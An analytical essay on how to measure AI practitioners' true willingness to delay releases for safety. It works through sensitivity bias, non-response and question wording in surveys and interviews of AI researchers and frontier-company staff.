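# Measuring whether AI practitioners would really trade safety for speed

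## What is being measured, and why people may not answer truthfully

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to decide how long to test a system before releasing it, and how much to spend on safety before training a more capable one. A company that takes longer can lose customers, investors or its lead over competitors. AI practitioners, meaning people who research, build or manage AI systems, often say that safety should come first. In 2026 many also said that development should slow down, including the heads of several frontier companies (companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). People give up little by saying these things, and a researcher who ticks a box in favour of safety may please an employer or a colleague. Finding out what practitioners would really sacrifice therefore requires asking about the right thing and getting an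 honest answer, both of which are hard.

### The trade-off

The quantity to be measured is the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk, such as a fall from 2% to 1% in the chance that a new model helps somebody carry out a serious cyberattack. What they give up could be time, revenue or competitive position. For time, we can write D(r) for the longest delay the person would accept for a risk reduction r. Someone whose D(r) is six months would accept a three-month delay but refuse a nine-month one. A person can speak warmly of safety and still have a D(r) of zero, meaning they would accept no delay at all.

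Most survey questions about safety don't ask about this trade-off. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked how much "society" should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now, and 70% of the 1,329 people who answered that question said more. But the question doesn't specify what would be given up. The money could come from anywhere, and respondents were asked about society's priorities rather than those of their own laboratory.

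That agreement did not extend to speed. When asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. If the people who answered the two questions held similar views, at least half of those who wanted more priority for safety research did not want slower progress. A person can want both more safety research and faster AI without contradiction, so we can't infer a preference about speed from a preference about safety research.

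Even the speed question leaves out competition, the hardest part of the decision, because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally. Willingness to accept delay for safety is unilateral if it holds even when competitors do not accept delay, and conditional if it depends on enough others doing the same. One person might accept a delay of two weeks alone, but a year if others slowed too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, 1,171 employees of frontier companies describe each company as under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing the whole frontier. Signing it is evidence of conditional willingness at most. Anthropic's chief executive is more specific about the trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two", well used, could greatly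 reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. However, he means a coordinated slowdown and expects it to work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the delay he describes would involve little commercial sacrifice.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer if all slowed, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so it would race even if it knew that all the others had slowed. In what game theorists call an assurance game, a company would slow once it could trust the others to do the same. The two kinds of company look the same while everybody is racing, and both can call for coordination, so asking whether the industry should slow down together won't distinguish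 them. Their answers might differ if they were asked, "If your competitors had already slowed, would you hold back too, or take the lead?"

A person's preference is also different from their employer's policy. An engineer may favour three more months of testing but have no say in the decision. The engineer and the company also stand to lose different things. A delay that loses the company a quarter's revenue may not affect a salaried engineer's pay, while an engineer who resigns in protest loses a job but does the company little harm. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but they compete with each other and work under a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. A company may therefore keep going even if many of its employees would rather it stopped.

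One statement will serve as an example throughout: "I would release a model before its safety tests were finished if a competitor were about to release." Agreeing indicates low unilateral willingness in one situation. The statement doesn't specify how long the tests would take or how much risk they would remove, so the answers can't give us D(r) and only sort respondents into those who agree and those who disagree. Staff who don't decide on releases may answer by predicting what their employer would do, unless the statement adds "if the decision were yours". Unlike the question about society's priorities, the statement includes a competitor and a downside to waiting. Many people would rather not admit that they agree with it. Survey researchers use the term "sensitive item" for a statement that some respondents would not answer truthfully if asked directly.

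### Who is listening

Social desirability bias is the error that occurs when people give the answer they think others approve of instead of the true one. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, consider the term imprecise because it doesn't specify whose approval matters or why the respondent should care. They prefer "sensitivity bias", which also covers fear of fines, dismissal or violence. For an employee worried about a manager, disapproval and punishment come from the same person, so the older term is adequate for both.

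According to their theory the bias arises for a given respondent only if four things are all true:

1. The respondent has an audience in mind, which may be a person, a group or an organisation.
2. The respondent thinks this audience can learn the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The respondent has a view about which answer the audience prefers.
4. The respondent expects a cost for giving a different answer. The cost may fall on the respondent or on somebody else.

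All four are about what the respondent believes. An anonymous survey removes the second condition only for people who trust the anonymity.

Respondents may mislead themselves as well as other people. An engineer who knows she would release early but ticks "disagree" is misleading others. Her colleague ticks the same box and believes his answer, because he can't bear to think of himself as someone who would cut the tests short. Privacy can help the engineer answer truthfully but not her colleague, because, as Blair and colleagues note, a technique that hides answers from the interviewer can't hide them from the person giving them. Self-deception can also lead people to favour speed. People who have spent their careers making models more capable have a reason to believe that the danger is small, since the alternative is guilt or a difficult change of field.

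The theory also assumes that each respondent has a single true answer to hide. I would guess that this is false for many practitioners who have never faced a release decision.

 For them the survey may create the answer that it records.

Five audiences matter most to an AI practitioner answering the example item. The entries below are educated guesses, which a researcher could check by asking respondents what they think each audience wants to hear.

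| Audience | Can it learn the answer? | Which answer does it probably prefer? | Possible cost of the other answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer | Yes in a staff survey; perhaps in an outside one, if the team is small | "Disagree" where the company advertises its caution; possibly "agree" in the middle of a race | Promotion, job |
| Colleagues | Yes, if the subject comes up at work or the answer leaks | "Disagree" on a safety team; less clear on a product team | Standing, friendships |
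| Survey team | Yes, unless the survey is anonymous | Whatever respondents infer from the sponsor's name | Embarrassment |
| Public | Yes for a named executive; for others, only the published totals | "Disagree" | Reputation of the person or the company |
| Regulators | As for the public, unless they can demand records | "Disagree" for most; officials worried about China may care more about speed | New rules, investigations |

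The employer deserves more attention than it gets in most survey research, which usually focuses on the interviewer. Blair and colleagues cite work on Russia in which respondents may have had their employer in mind, because employers have special means of retaliation. The fourth condition also creates a problem for surveys of frontier companies. Even if researchers protect every individual perfectly, a loyal employee still has a reason to tick "disagree" if they publish the share of each company's staff who would release early, since a high figure would hurt the company.

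### The approved answer can change

In 2022, AI researchers may have felt pressure to understate their concern for safety rather than exaggerate it. A forum post that year, written to explain the machine learning field to people worried about AI risk, called safety and value alignment "generally toxic words" among researchers, who often derided talk of superintelligence as unserious. When a reader objected that a 2016 survey of AI researchers seemed to show more sympathy, one of the post's writers replied that surveys "do not always convey how people actually feel", and that agreeing that an argument points at an important problem is very different from agreeing that people should work on it now. The post's description rested mainly on one researcher's experience, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

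Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September 2026. An employee who thinks a slowdown is pointless now has to disagree with the boss to say so. Only days later, however, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over a coordinated slowdown. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the year, the workplace and the exact question. At the same company, calling for a joint slowdown may have become the safe answer while admitting to an early release has become more dangerous.

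### How misreporting changes a result

Let π be the true share of practitioners who would release early. Let u be the share of those people who deny it, and o the share of everyone else who falsely say that they would. Then

observed share = π(1 − u) + (1 − π)o

The first term is the share of people who truthfully agree, and the second is the share who falsely agree. As an invented example, if 40% would release early (π = 0.40), half of them deny it (u = 0.50), and 5% of the rest falsely claim they would (o = 0.05), the survey estimate would be 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.23, or 23% instead of the true 40%. That 17-point error is larger than most of the biases Blair and colleagues found in their review of mainly political topics, which were typically below 10 points.

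It is difficult to work back from the observed share to the true share, π. Rearranging gives π = (observed share − o) / (1 − u − o), which has three unknowns and only one observed number. If we keep o at 0.05, an observed 23% fits a true share of 26% when a quarter of early releasers deny it (u = 0.25), and 72% when seven in ten do (u = 0.70). Recruiting more respondents makes the 23% more precise but doesn't help determine u or o.

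The two rates can be very unequal. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, used answers to several related questions to estimate how people misreport their sexual orientation. They estimated that about 28.8% of non-heterosexual respondents described themselves as heterosexual, while heterosexual respondents answered truthfully. Concealment also varied by party, at 47.3% among non-heterosexual Republicans and 25.6% among non-heterosexual Democrats. Suppose 40% of company staff and 40% of academics would release early, but the staff concealed it at the first of those rates and the academics at the second. A survey would then find 21% among the staff and 30% among the academics, a nine-point difference produced entirely by concealment.

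Misreporting in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Hatz and Randahl (2024) studied this possibility with simulations in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*. For example, a company might have equal numbers of safety and product staff, with 40% of each group willing to release early. If half of the early releasers on the safety side deny it, the survey finds 20% there. If nobody on the product side denies it, but a third of the cautious staff falsely say they would release early, the survey finds 60%. The company-wide figure is still correct at 40%, but each team's figure is wrong by 20 percentage points. Hatz and Randahl advise researchers to work out in advance which groups might find which answer sensitive, and to analyse those groups separately.

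The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. Suppose 40% of researchers wanted slower progress in both 2022 and 2026. If 30% of that group hid their view in 2022, and 20% of the other researchers falsely claimed to share it in 2026, support would appear to rise from 28% to 52% without anybody changing their mind.

### Errors with other causes

Even if every respondent is honest, a survey can mislead through non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from those who do not. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the US public, included 6.2% of the researchers it invited in its sample. Its invitations revealed only that the survey concerned AI, which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views on the specific topic. The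 audience at a Harvard University event is an extreme case of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee arrived with an estimate of 40–60% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, whereas the median AI researcher had given 5% to a similar question. The questions also differed in wording and date, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Non-response can overlap with social desirability bias when people abandon a survey because a question makes them uncomfortable.

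Wording can change answers a lot even when respondents have no one to please. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. It is hard to think of anyone the longer answer would please. In the example item, "before its safety tests were finished" and "after most of its safety tests" could describe the same release but get quite different answers.

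Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. A manager may sincerely expect to wait for the tests, but find that the remaining ones seem less important when a competitor is two days from launching. A promise of anonymity would not have changed the manager's answer, because the manager was not hiding anything. Past conduct is better evidence here, provided that somebody can check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which is a claim about past events that outsiders can at least try to verify.

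Strategic answers are meant to influence policy. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Berkowitz, who reported the challenge, also suggested that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms. Neither remark establishes what the executives privately want, but it is easy to profess conditional willingness if you expect the condition never to be met. Strategic answers to the example item could bias the result in either direction. A practitioner who wants binding rules might agree with it to show that voluntary restraint will fail, and one who opposes them might disagree to show that companies can look after themselves.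 Anonymity wouldn't stop either of them, because they hope to influence the published total.

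## Direct surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers about safety, pace and regulation. They usually email people who have recently published a paper on AI, which leaves out engineers at frontier companies who never publish. Most respondents work at universities, so the surveys are better evidence about academics than about the people who decide when a model is ready for release.

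### AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2022 round, Grace and colleagues invited a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 they added four more venues and invited every author whose address they could find. They offered each respondent $50, or an equal donation to charity, for a survey they estimated would take about 16 minutes. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

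In each round, the team asked some respondents how much society should prioritize safety research, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". The share who wanted more was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016, so that year's figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain the 21-point rise from 2016 to 2023, but the small change between 2022 and 2023 could easily be chance.

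It is less clear what the respondents who answered "more" wanted, because the survey defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems instead of improving their capabilities. Its examples included making machine learning easier for humans to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), research on long-term existential risks, and policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI. A researcher who wants more money for formal verification and one who fears human extinction would both answer "more". Some respondents presumably work on these subjects themselves, so the socially approved answer might also help them get funding.

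The comparison with the current level also makes the trend harder to interpret. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2023, a researcher whose ideal amount stayed the same should have become less likely to ask for more. The rise therefore suggests either that the amount researchers wanted grew faster than the research did, or that it became easier to say they wanted more.

One set of questions in the same surveys does mention an alternative. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The 2022 forum discussion drew this distinction between calling a problem important, which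 researchers can do for any number of problems, and spending limited time on it.

There is also some evidence that respondents were not simply trying to please a survey team with a known interest in existential risk. In 2023 the team asked 671 of them to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent". Respondents who wanted to look worried would have avoided those answers, though the answers might have pleased their colleagues.

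On pace, the roughly 35% of respondents who preferred slower progress in 2023 had chosen one of two quite different answers:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Even with a guarantee that the change would affect all projects equally, only one respondent in twenty wanted a large slowdown.

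These results date from October 2023, and "current speed" in the table means the speed of progress at that time. If progress is faster now, someone who chose that answer could want a slowdown today without having changed their mind about the ideal speed. Adding everyone who chose it to those who already wanted slower progress would give 62%. In Grace (2025, *FAQ*), the survey's lead researcher described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon", and the journal article published the same month covers only 2022 and 2023.

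*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% from 2023, which concerned "global AI progress". Global progress includes the respondent's own work, whereas frontier development happens at a handful of companies, so an academic may find it easier to support slowing frontier development. "Slowing or stopping" also covers everything from a few weeks' delay to a permanent ban. The new figure is a reason to look for a change in opinion, but how strongly it indicates one depends on the sample, the response rate and the exact question.

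### Surveys by other teams

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and they published findings on ethics and governance in 2021. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (about 20%) took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent to the 2019 survey gave a 2% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The AI Impacts surveys, which used the same categories of outcome, found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The estimate evidently depends on who is asking and when, and the difference between 2% and 5% could matter a lot to someone deciding how long a delay to accept.

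The largest survey comes from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 unpaid respondents, collected in June and July 2024. The invitees were found through an online repository of research papers that people at companies also use, but 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included people in government as well as industry. Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater or that the two balanced.

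Tech Brew (2025) reported, from what appears to be the same survey, that four in ten respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour of pushing ahead. Somebody who would accept even a week's delay for an important safety test ought to reject "as quickly as possible", so we can learn very little from disagreement about how much delay a person would tolerate. Agreement suggests a real preference for speed, although some people may have understood the phrase to mean "as quickly as is safely possible". Respondents who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of work) was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development.

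The evidence on regulation has similar limits. Almost all respondents in the UCL survey agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but regulators could do so without delaying any product. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who shared the public's desire for more regulation. Like support for more safety research, this desire doesn't specify who would bear the burden.

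Limits on training data would more clearly hurt companies, which would have to pay more or use less data if they needed creators' permission. According to Tech Brew, 25% of respondents who worked in the AI industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission. The gap between industry and the public is small, and people in industry may have other reasons for their view, but it is in the direction you would expect from self-interest.

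### Which questions name a cost?

A question can reveal D(r), a person's longest acceptable delay, only if it specifies both the delay and the reduction in risk. Most of the questions above specify neither. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 of its members with a question that appears to come closer, because it made them choose between two goals. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% prioritized "the direct pursuit of AGI".

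| What researchers judged | Result | What they would have to give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society's priority for safety research, 2023 | 70% wanted more | Nothing specified |
| Value of working on Russell's problem today, 2023 | Not generally above other AI problems | Work on other problems |
| Best rate of global AI progress, 2023 | About 35% preferred slower | Speed, shared equally by everyone |
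| Developing AI as quickly as possible, 2024 | 40% against, 29% in favour | An unspecified amount of speed |
| Acceptable balance of risk and benefit, or direct pursuit of AGI | 77% to 23% | Direct pursuit of AGI, for an unspecified time |

The AAAI question, which seems to pose a trade-off between safety and speed, is worded in a way that favours the safety option. That option describes the balance of risk and benefit as "acceptable", and few people would say they preferred systems with an unacceptable one. The alternative, "direct pursuit of AGI", sounds single-minded and mentions none of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. If the choice had been between "developing AI that could cure major diseases" and "meeting additional risk requirements", the second option would still be about safety but would sound like paperwork, and I would expect far fewer than 77% to choose it.

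The two goals are also compatible. A company could pursue AGI directly while insisting on an acceptable balance of risk and benefit at every step, and frontier companies say they are doing roughly this. An executive at such a company could truthfully choose the first option without changing the release schedule.

Even a respondent who took the choice at face value could have picked the first option for reasons unrelated to safety. In the same survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who expects the direct pursuit of AGI to fail gives up nothing by rejecting it. To interpret the 77% as willingness to sacrifice progress, we would want to know how many of those people thought that direct pursuit would produce any.

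Asking researchers whether they agree that safety research slows AI progress creates a different problem. The question is about cause and effect, so the answer doesn't show which of the two a person would choose in a conflict. Disagreeing is also more comfortable. It lets a safety researcher defend the usefulness of safety work, and it lets a product manager say that the company can have both safety and speed. Agreeing can sound like a complaint about colleagues on the safety team. Suppose two people disagree, one because she thinks safe systems sell better and the other because he has never seen a safety test delay anything. We still don't know what either would do if a test took three months and a competitor was about to release its system.

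The surveys are still useful for showing which views researchers commonly express when asked, and the answers to the question about pace rule out a consensus in 2023 for slowing down.

### Who answers

Both AI Impacts and the UCL team heard back from a small minority of the people they contacted, and each has criticised the other's methods. In her *FAQ*, Grace put the response rate of the UCL survey at 4%, compared with 15% for her own. O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures for the UCL survey are arithmetically correct, because they count different people:

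| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The UCL team's 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the survey, while its 4% rate counts only people whose answers the team analysed, after it excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. The team says it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts' 15% is slightly higher than any comparable figure in the table because Grace and colleagues removed 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed. It also includes people who answered some questions but didn't finish. The AI Impacts rate is at least twice as high as the UCL rate, whichever stage we use.

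How far a low response rate misleads depends on how different the missing people are. If a fraction r of the invited people answer, a share p of them hold some view, and a share q of the non-respondents hold it, then

share of everyone invited = rp + (1 − r)q

With a response rate of 15% and 70% of respondents wanting more safety research, a majority of all invited researchers wanted more as long as over roughly 46% of non-respondents did. To overturn that majority, non-respondents would have to be about 24 points less supportive than respondents, which is possible but would be a big difference. Non-response could more easily change the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, 58% of respondents put that chance at 5% or more. The median for everyone would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, a gap of nine points.

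The UCL survey had a response rate of 4.3%, so the true average among everyone invited depends almost entirely on people who didn't answer. The survey has more respondents than AI Impacts', but a larger sample reduces only random error and can't correct for a tendency of interested or annoyed people to answer more often.

Grace and colleagues checked who was missing from the AI Impacts survey by looking up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, so giving industry more weight would probably not change that estimate.

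For questions about delay, the shortage of industry staff is a greater concern because their employers would lose business. Weighting can correct for having too few people from industry if those who answered resemble those who didn't. But employees who feel free to answer an outside survey may also feel freer to disagree with their company, and weighting can't recover the opinions of colleagues who didn't respond.

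The vague invitation was meant to stop people from deciding whether to take part based on their views about risk, but it could not fully prevent this. The emails linked to earlier surveys and named some of the researchers, and anyone could look at the first pages before answering. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering a question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Losing respondents like him could bias the result, though he is only one person.

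Grace acknowledges that some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up around 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. Suppose that 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that the rest resembled the respondents. About 53% of all invited researchers would then still give at least 5%, and the median would not fall. Sceptics would have to make up around 16% of non-respondents to lower it.

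Her best evidence concerns the opposite worry, that people already alarmed about AI were more willing to take part. Among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also 5%. This makes it hard to argue that committed campaigners produced the result. It is not evidence about sceptics who stayed away, because they are missing from this group too.

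The same check raises a question about the quality of the answers, because the survey's description of "very little" thought included not being able to remember thinking about the subject. People who chose that option are less likely to have joined the survey to make a point, but they may have come up with their 5% on the spot.

### Does the question create the concern?

Critics of the AI Impacts survey also object to its questions. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Dietterich similarly complained that asking people how likely AI is to wipe out humanity already suggests that it might.

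Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. The team also asked about extremely bad outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% or 10% each time. Although such forecasts lack a reliable basis, she argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

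The last reply is convincing, though limited in scope. A survey can show that concern is widespread even if its numbers are not accurate forecasts. The agreement between the four versions is weaker evidence, because all of them mention human extinction and ask for a probability. We would expect them to agree even if being asked to assign a probability to extinction raised people's answers.

The way a survey asks about existential risk from AI may affect researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave answers nearly a millionfold apart depending on how they were asked. People who saw the odds of some rare events as examples gave much lower estimates. The team thinks AI researchers may be less easily swayed because of their training in quantitative methods. A smaller effect seems plausible, but a researcher who says 5% might still say 0.5%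 after seeing such examples.

The UCL team avoided this problem by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3% named existential risk. More common answers included malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the result as very different from the familiar story of computer scientists fixated on extinction.

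Yet the 3% does not contradict AI Impacts' median of 5%. The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk, while the 5% is the probability of extinction that a typical researcher gave. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of making elections less trustworthy might well name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she expects it to happen. If every researcher thought as she does, the UCL team would have found 0% naming existential risk, and AI Impacts would still have found a median of 5%.

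The two surveys agree on similar questions. AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the UCL survey, disinformation was among the top three harms that researchers selected from a list. The classification of the open answers also matters, because some people who had catastrophe in mind may have been counted in a separate category. The UCL team put 4% of answers under "alignment and control", which covers worries about keeping AI systems in line with human values or under human control.

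The open question better shows which concerns researchers raise unprompted, but it doesn't measure how much delay they would accept. Someone who worries mainly about misinformation might want to delay a model by six months to improve its safeguards. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might want no delay, because they expect it would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

### What anonymity and payment can repair

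Grace and colleagues told invitees that they would anonymize the results. However, they emailed each person a private link, and a nervous employee might wonder whether the team could use it to trace their answers. Giving everyone the same link could reduce that worry, but would make it harder to stop people from answering twice or passing the link to friends.

Anonymity helps most when a question is sensitive, and few of the questions in these surveys are. Hardly anyone would lose a job for wanting society to do more safety research. Anonymity would matter more for the example item about releasing a model before its safety tests are finished, but none of the survey questions discussed here asks researchers to admit to anything like that. The main weakness of these questions is that researchers can answer them honestly without revealing what they would sacrifice.

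Paying respondents can bring in people who have no strong feelings about AI risk, which makes the sample less dependent on enthusiasts and opponents. Before the main 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone. The UCL survey offered no such payment.

For a survey that takes a median of 16 minutes, $50 works out to nearly $190 an hour, which is generous for a graduate student but may not impress a senior engineer at a frontier company. The payment could even make the sample more academic if students respond to the money and well-paid engineers don't. It also doesn't reward honesty, because respondents get the same $50 whether they answer carefully, carelessly or dishonestly.

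Neither remedy reaches people the survey never invited. The large samples above that drew on conferences or paper repositories miss staff who don't publish, including many of the managers who approve releases. Interviews can reach some of them. Until surveys do too, similar estimates of extinction risk from academics and industry authors are weak evidence that a professor and a release manager would accept the same delay.

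## What executives and company staff say

The release of a frontier model depends on perhaps a few dozen people at each company. How long they would wait for the sake of safety matters far more than how long an academic would, but they are much harder to question.

There are too few chief executives of frontier AI companies for a survey to keep their answers anonymous. Suppose a survey team put the example item about early release to five of them and published only the number who agreed. If all five agreed, everyone would know what each had said. If four agreed, the one who didn't would know how the other four had answered.

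Many employees have also signed agreements not to discuss unreleased models and internal debates, which questions about release decisions bring up. Those who can talk may need permission from the legal or communications department, so a refusal may reflect company policy, and an answer may give the company's view instead of their own. Even an honest, private reply can become public if a court or regulator demands the researchers' records.

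### Interviews with researchers

Interviews can reach some company staff whom mass surveys miss. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that might take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Two earlier interview studies on the same subject interviewed only eight and five researchers.

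The team invited 182 people. It found seven of its participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the team asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. Some of the professional contacts came from a training programme in AI safety research that also funded the study. All of these routes still favoured people who already thought about the subject.

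Field and colleagues made participants anonymous by default, let them skip questions and review their quotes, and gave them 48 hours to change or withdraw their answers. They promised to delete the recordings and eventually the transcripts. They also told participants that their answers represented their own views, not necessarily those of any organisation. An employee worried about being identified would still have had to trust the interviewers, who knew everyone's identity. Google employees may also have worried that the calls were recorded on Google Meet. An appendix prints one doctoral student's university next to the student's quotes, possibly with permission. A similar detail could be enough to identify a scientist on a small team at a frontier company.

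Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make all the other risks worse.

This 80% can't be taken as the share among staff at frontier companies, or even among the 182 people the team contacted. The share who agreed among those 182 could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who didn't take part disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed. The count also depends on how the researchers sorted long conversations into categories. Field drew up the themes alone, and Claude, an AI model, helped classify participants' positions. The paper gives two figures for what looks like the same expectation, that companies will keep models capable of AI research for internal use. In the summary, the figure is 17 of 25 participants, but in the results section it is half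 of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company scientist said leaders raised these worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them". Another said academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and a doctoral student said people who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

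So in 2025, a year before chief executives called for a slower pace, it was already acceptable to express worry at some companies, though awkward at some universities. If a few company scientists exaggerated their concern and a few academics played theirs down, the gap in the interviews would be wider than the actual one. But the gap could also be real, because company staff see results before anyone else does, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company.

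The interviewers came closest to the trade-off between safety and speed when they asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Participants who largely agreed about the danger were split over red lines, but almost all of them favoured transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research. Reporting is a small burden for a company, while a red line could stop its work. One company scientist objected that a threshold chosen now might turn out to be harmless, in which case "we may be actively harming ourselves actually by banning future progress". Another expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare".

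Both objections are reasonable, and either could come from someone who cares a lot about safety or from someone who would refuse any delay. To tell the two apart, an interviewer could ask, "If the threshold were right and you could verify that everyone obeyed it, how long a delay would you accept?" The published questions include nothing like this.

The study also leaves out the executives who set the pace at frontier companies. It lists all eleven current and former frontier-company participants as research scientists. A startup founder in the sample thought that many researchers were preoccupied with superintelligence while their companies had to show revenue growth to raise "another $20 billion every year". If that is right, even a perfect survey of researchers could be a poor guide to what their employers will do.

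### Launch deadlines and missing surveys

Older interview studies describe how companies push safety work aside even when the staff responsible for it care. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners about efforts to make AI systems fairer and more accountable. They found that companies often acted only under outside pressure, and that staff got little credit for such work under the usual performance measures. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches, and took personal risks when they raised problems.

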